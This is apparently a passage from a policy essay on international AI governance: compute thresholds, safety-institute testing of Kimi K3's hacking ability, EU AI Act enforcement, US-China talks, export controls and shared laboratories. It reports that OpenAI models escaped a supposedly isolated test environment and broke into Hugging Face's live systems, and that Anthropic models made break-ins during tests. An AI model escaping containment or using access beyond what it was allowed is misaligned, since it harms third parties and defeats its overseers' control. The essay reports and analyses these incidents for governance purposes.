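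If the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold a year, as CNAS forecast, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 20 months. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but it will then cover more small developers with harmless models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough, but somebody has to test the model first.

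### Testing across borders

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in November 2024 by ten governments: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Members compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release.

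In July 2026, the British and American institutes showed what such cooperation can achieve by testing the hacking ability of Kimi K3, then China's strongest open-weight model. They published the results on 23 July, a week after its launch (Woodward and Rogoyski). In one test, the model had to write working attacks on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of the previous best open-weight model at 24 percent. However, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

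The other test was the simulated attack on a company network that K3 completed once in ten attempts. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models.

The comparison exaggerates the danger from the closed models, because the testers switched off safeguards that ordinary customers cannot remove. K3's overall hacking score is also uncertain, because it rests on the 41 browser flaws alone. But the test gave defenders a useful warning. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that no public model could finish a realistic simulated attack on a company, and four months later a model that anyone would soon be able to download had finished one.

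Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by 27 July, four days after the results came out. The warning could not prevent the release because neither government had authority over a company in Beijing. China's government had that authority but took no part in the test.

The AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 included far more countries but required less of them. About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that relies mainly on voluntary measures and shared technical resources for safety. One outcome was a "Trusted AI Commons", a collection of testing tools and guidance that any country can use. Leading developers also voluntarily committed to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve tests of their models in more languages.

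Better tests in Hindi or Swahili improve safety, since a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in another language. But nothing agreed at the Delhi summit limits what a developer may build. The American delegation said there that it rejected global governance of AI, so a stricter text would probably have lost the support of the United States, which has the most frontier developers.

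### Can a large market demand safety?

The European Union has no frontier developer, but it has about 450 million potential customers. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

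At Anthropic's reported revenue in May 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.35 billion, which the company spends on compute and infrastructure in 12 days. Losing the European market would cost it much more. But the Commission would find it hard to ban a leading model, because European companies and public bodies would lose access to it. In June 2026 the Commission was asking Washington to restore access to Anthropic's models.

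The first major case concerns what happens inside laboratories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the models were running with reduced safeguards. The models found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later disclosed break-ins by its own models during tests. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

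Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research means it does not cover such tests. If they are right, the EU can impose safety requirements on a model sold in Paris but not on the same model while it is being tested in San Francisco, where an accident could be just as harmful. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly conclude from the Hugging Face incident that regulators focus too much on the terms of model releases and too little on how companies contain and use their models.

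Open-weight models limit the EU's power in another way. The Commission could fine Moonshot or stop it from selling K3 in Europe, but it could not recall copies that Europeans had already downloaded. Market access therefore gives the EU considerable influence over what large companies document, test and report before they sell a model, but much less over secret research or free downloads. A country with 10 million customers would have little influence over any of these unless it joined with others.

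### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and China held their first AI dialogue under the current US administration shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. At the summit, the two sides agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it artificial intelligence throughout.

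Such a channel could still prevent a crisis. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake the break-in for a deliberate attack. A quick, honest message from Washington could stop Beijing from retaliating.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods may be safer than sharing information about progress, because in the race model nobody has a reason to hurry after learning how to detect a dangerous model, whereas knowing a rival's capability increases the risk.

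Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told other leaders there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

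On paper this goes further than the agreement between Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target or approves a whole campaign in advance. Neither side has announced a way to check what the other's armed forces do.

China's official language on AI risk has become stronger. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay makes it easier for Chinese officials and scientists to raise the subject with foreigners. But it does not commit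 the government to anything, and China also has a reason to stress shared danger because it wants the United States to relax its chip controls. Burdensome limits on Chinese developers would be better evidence of Beijing's intentions.

### Do export controls buy time or destroy trust?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a close race puts pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety, and that a clear lead would relieve it. The race model supports them up to a point. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader chooses this safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

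leader's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity

Chip controls that slow China down could increase both the lead and the enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, the leader's safety (lead divided by enmity) is 0.5. If new controls raise the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44. Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula cannot settle whether controls would improve safety, but it shows that a longer lead alone does not guarantee more caution.

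The case for export controls is also weaker under this formula, because only the leader's gap to the second team counts, and that team is usually American. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5's closest rival on the Artificial Analysis index was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, not Moonshot's Kimi K3. Holding back Moonshot does little to ease the pressure on Anthropic if OpenAI is closer. A national lead allows more time for safety only if American companies agree to use it that way or the government makes them.

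The damage to trust is harder to observe. BIS's remote access rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip restrictions as a test of the improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. Yet the summit went ahead, and Bessent still returned with an agreement. Similarly, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades during the Cold War, but the two superpowers still signed treaties limiting nuclear weapons.

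Treaties limiting missiles worked partly because each side could count the other's. An AI agreement with real limits would need a count of chips, which export controls could seriously undermine. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled chips to an international register would be giving Washington evidence against its suppliers. One solution would be an amnesty for declared chips, with legal access to more chips for companies that accept inspections. Washington could offer this only if it had export controls to relax.

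Export controls have not prevented modest cooperation so far, and the United States can offer to ease them in negotiations. But there is no guarantee that the time they gain will be put to use, and they make China's computing power harder to verify. They would do more for safety if the United States said what China could do to have them eased.

### Coalitions and shared laboratories

Middle powers could work together to influence frontier developers, but many have other priorities. Stanford's workshop memo reports that debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risks. Governments worry more about dependence on foreign companies, lost jobs and the sale of their data. After the June 2026 order, most of the international reaction was about America's "kill switch", although the order was also a sign that models were becoming dangerous. An offer of frontier access in return for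 safety commitments may therefore appeal to many governments only because of the access.

One proposal is a "third stack", built on open-weight models and a mix of hardware, as an alternative to American and Chinese technology. According to the Stanford memo, it is viable only if a coalition agrees on common standards for buying AI and pools its members' purchasing power. The United States might see this as a threat and offer individual members better terms if they leave.

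Phillips-Robins and colleagues instead want a loose, US-led coalition of democracies. Its members could recognise each other's safety tests, report incidents in a common format and research safeguards together. The coalition would have access to the leading developers, which the third stack would lack. But its members would depend on American goodwill, and leaving China out would limit any agreement on how fast frontier AI should advance.

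A shared laboratory is more ambitious. Sastry and colleagues list a joint "megaproject" among the possible uses of compute policy, and supporters often compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. If governments pooled their chips, such a laboratory could train models at frontier scale.

Whether that would improve safety depends on who joins. Merging existing frontier developers would reduce the number of teams in the race, while a new laboratory run by middle powers would add one. In the race model with μ = 2, e = 1 and no information about capabilities, going from three teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 33 to 50 percent. A public laboratory might have less enmity toward its rivals and publish its safety research, which would offset some of this increase, but governments that had spent billions of dollars to catch up would also want results.

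A shared testing laboratory would avoid this problem and cost far less. The National Cyber Security Centre estimated that one full attempt at its simulated company attack costs about £65, so a thousand would cost about £65,000. Kimi K3 runs on two servers, which any middle power can afford. Staff would cost more, because people who can design such tests can earn very high salaries at the companies they would be testing.

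The laboratory would also need access to closed models before their release, and developers have little reason to give early access to a single small country. A group of governments could make such access a condition of public contracts. The EU is the obvious first member, because it already has the legal power to evaluate models and could share the work with Japan, South Korea and others with their own institutes.
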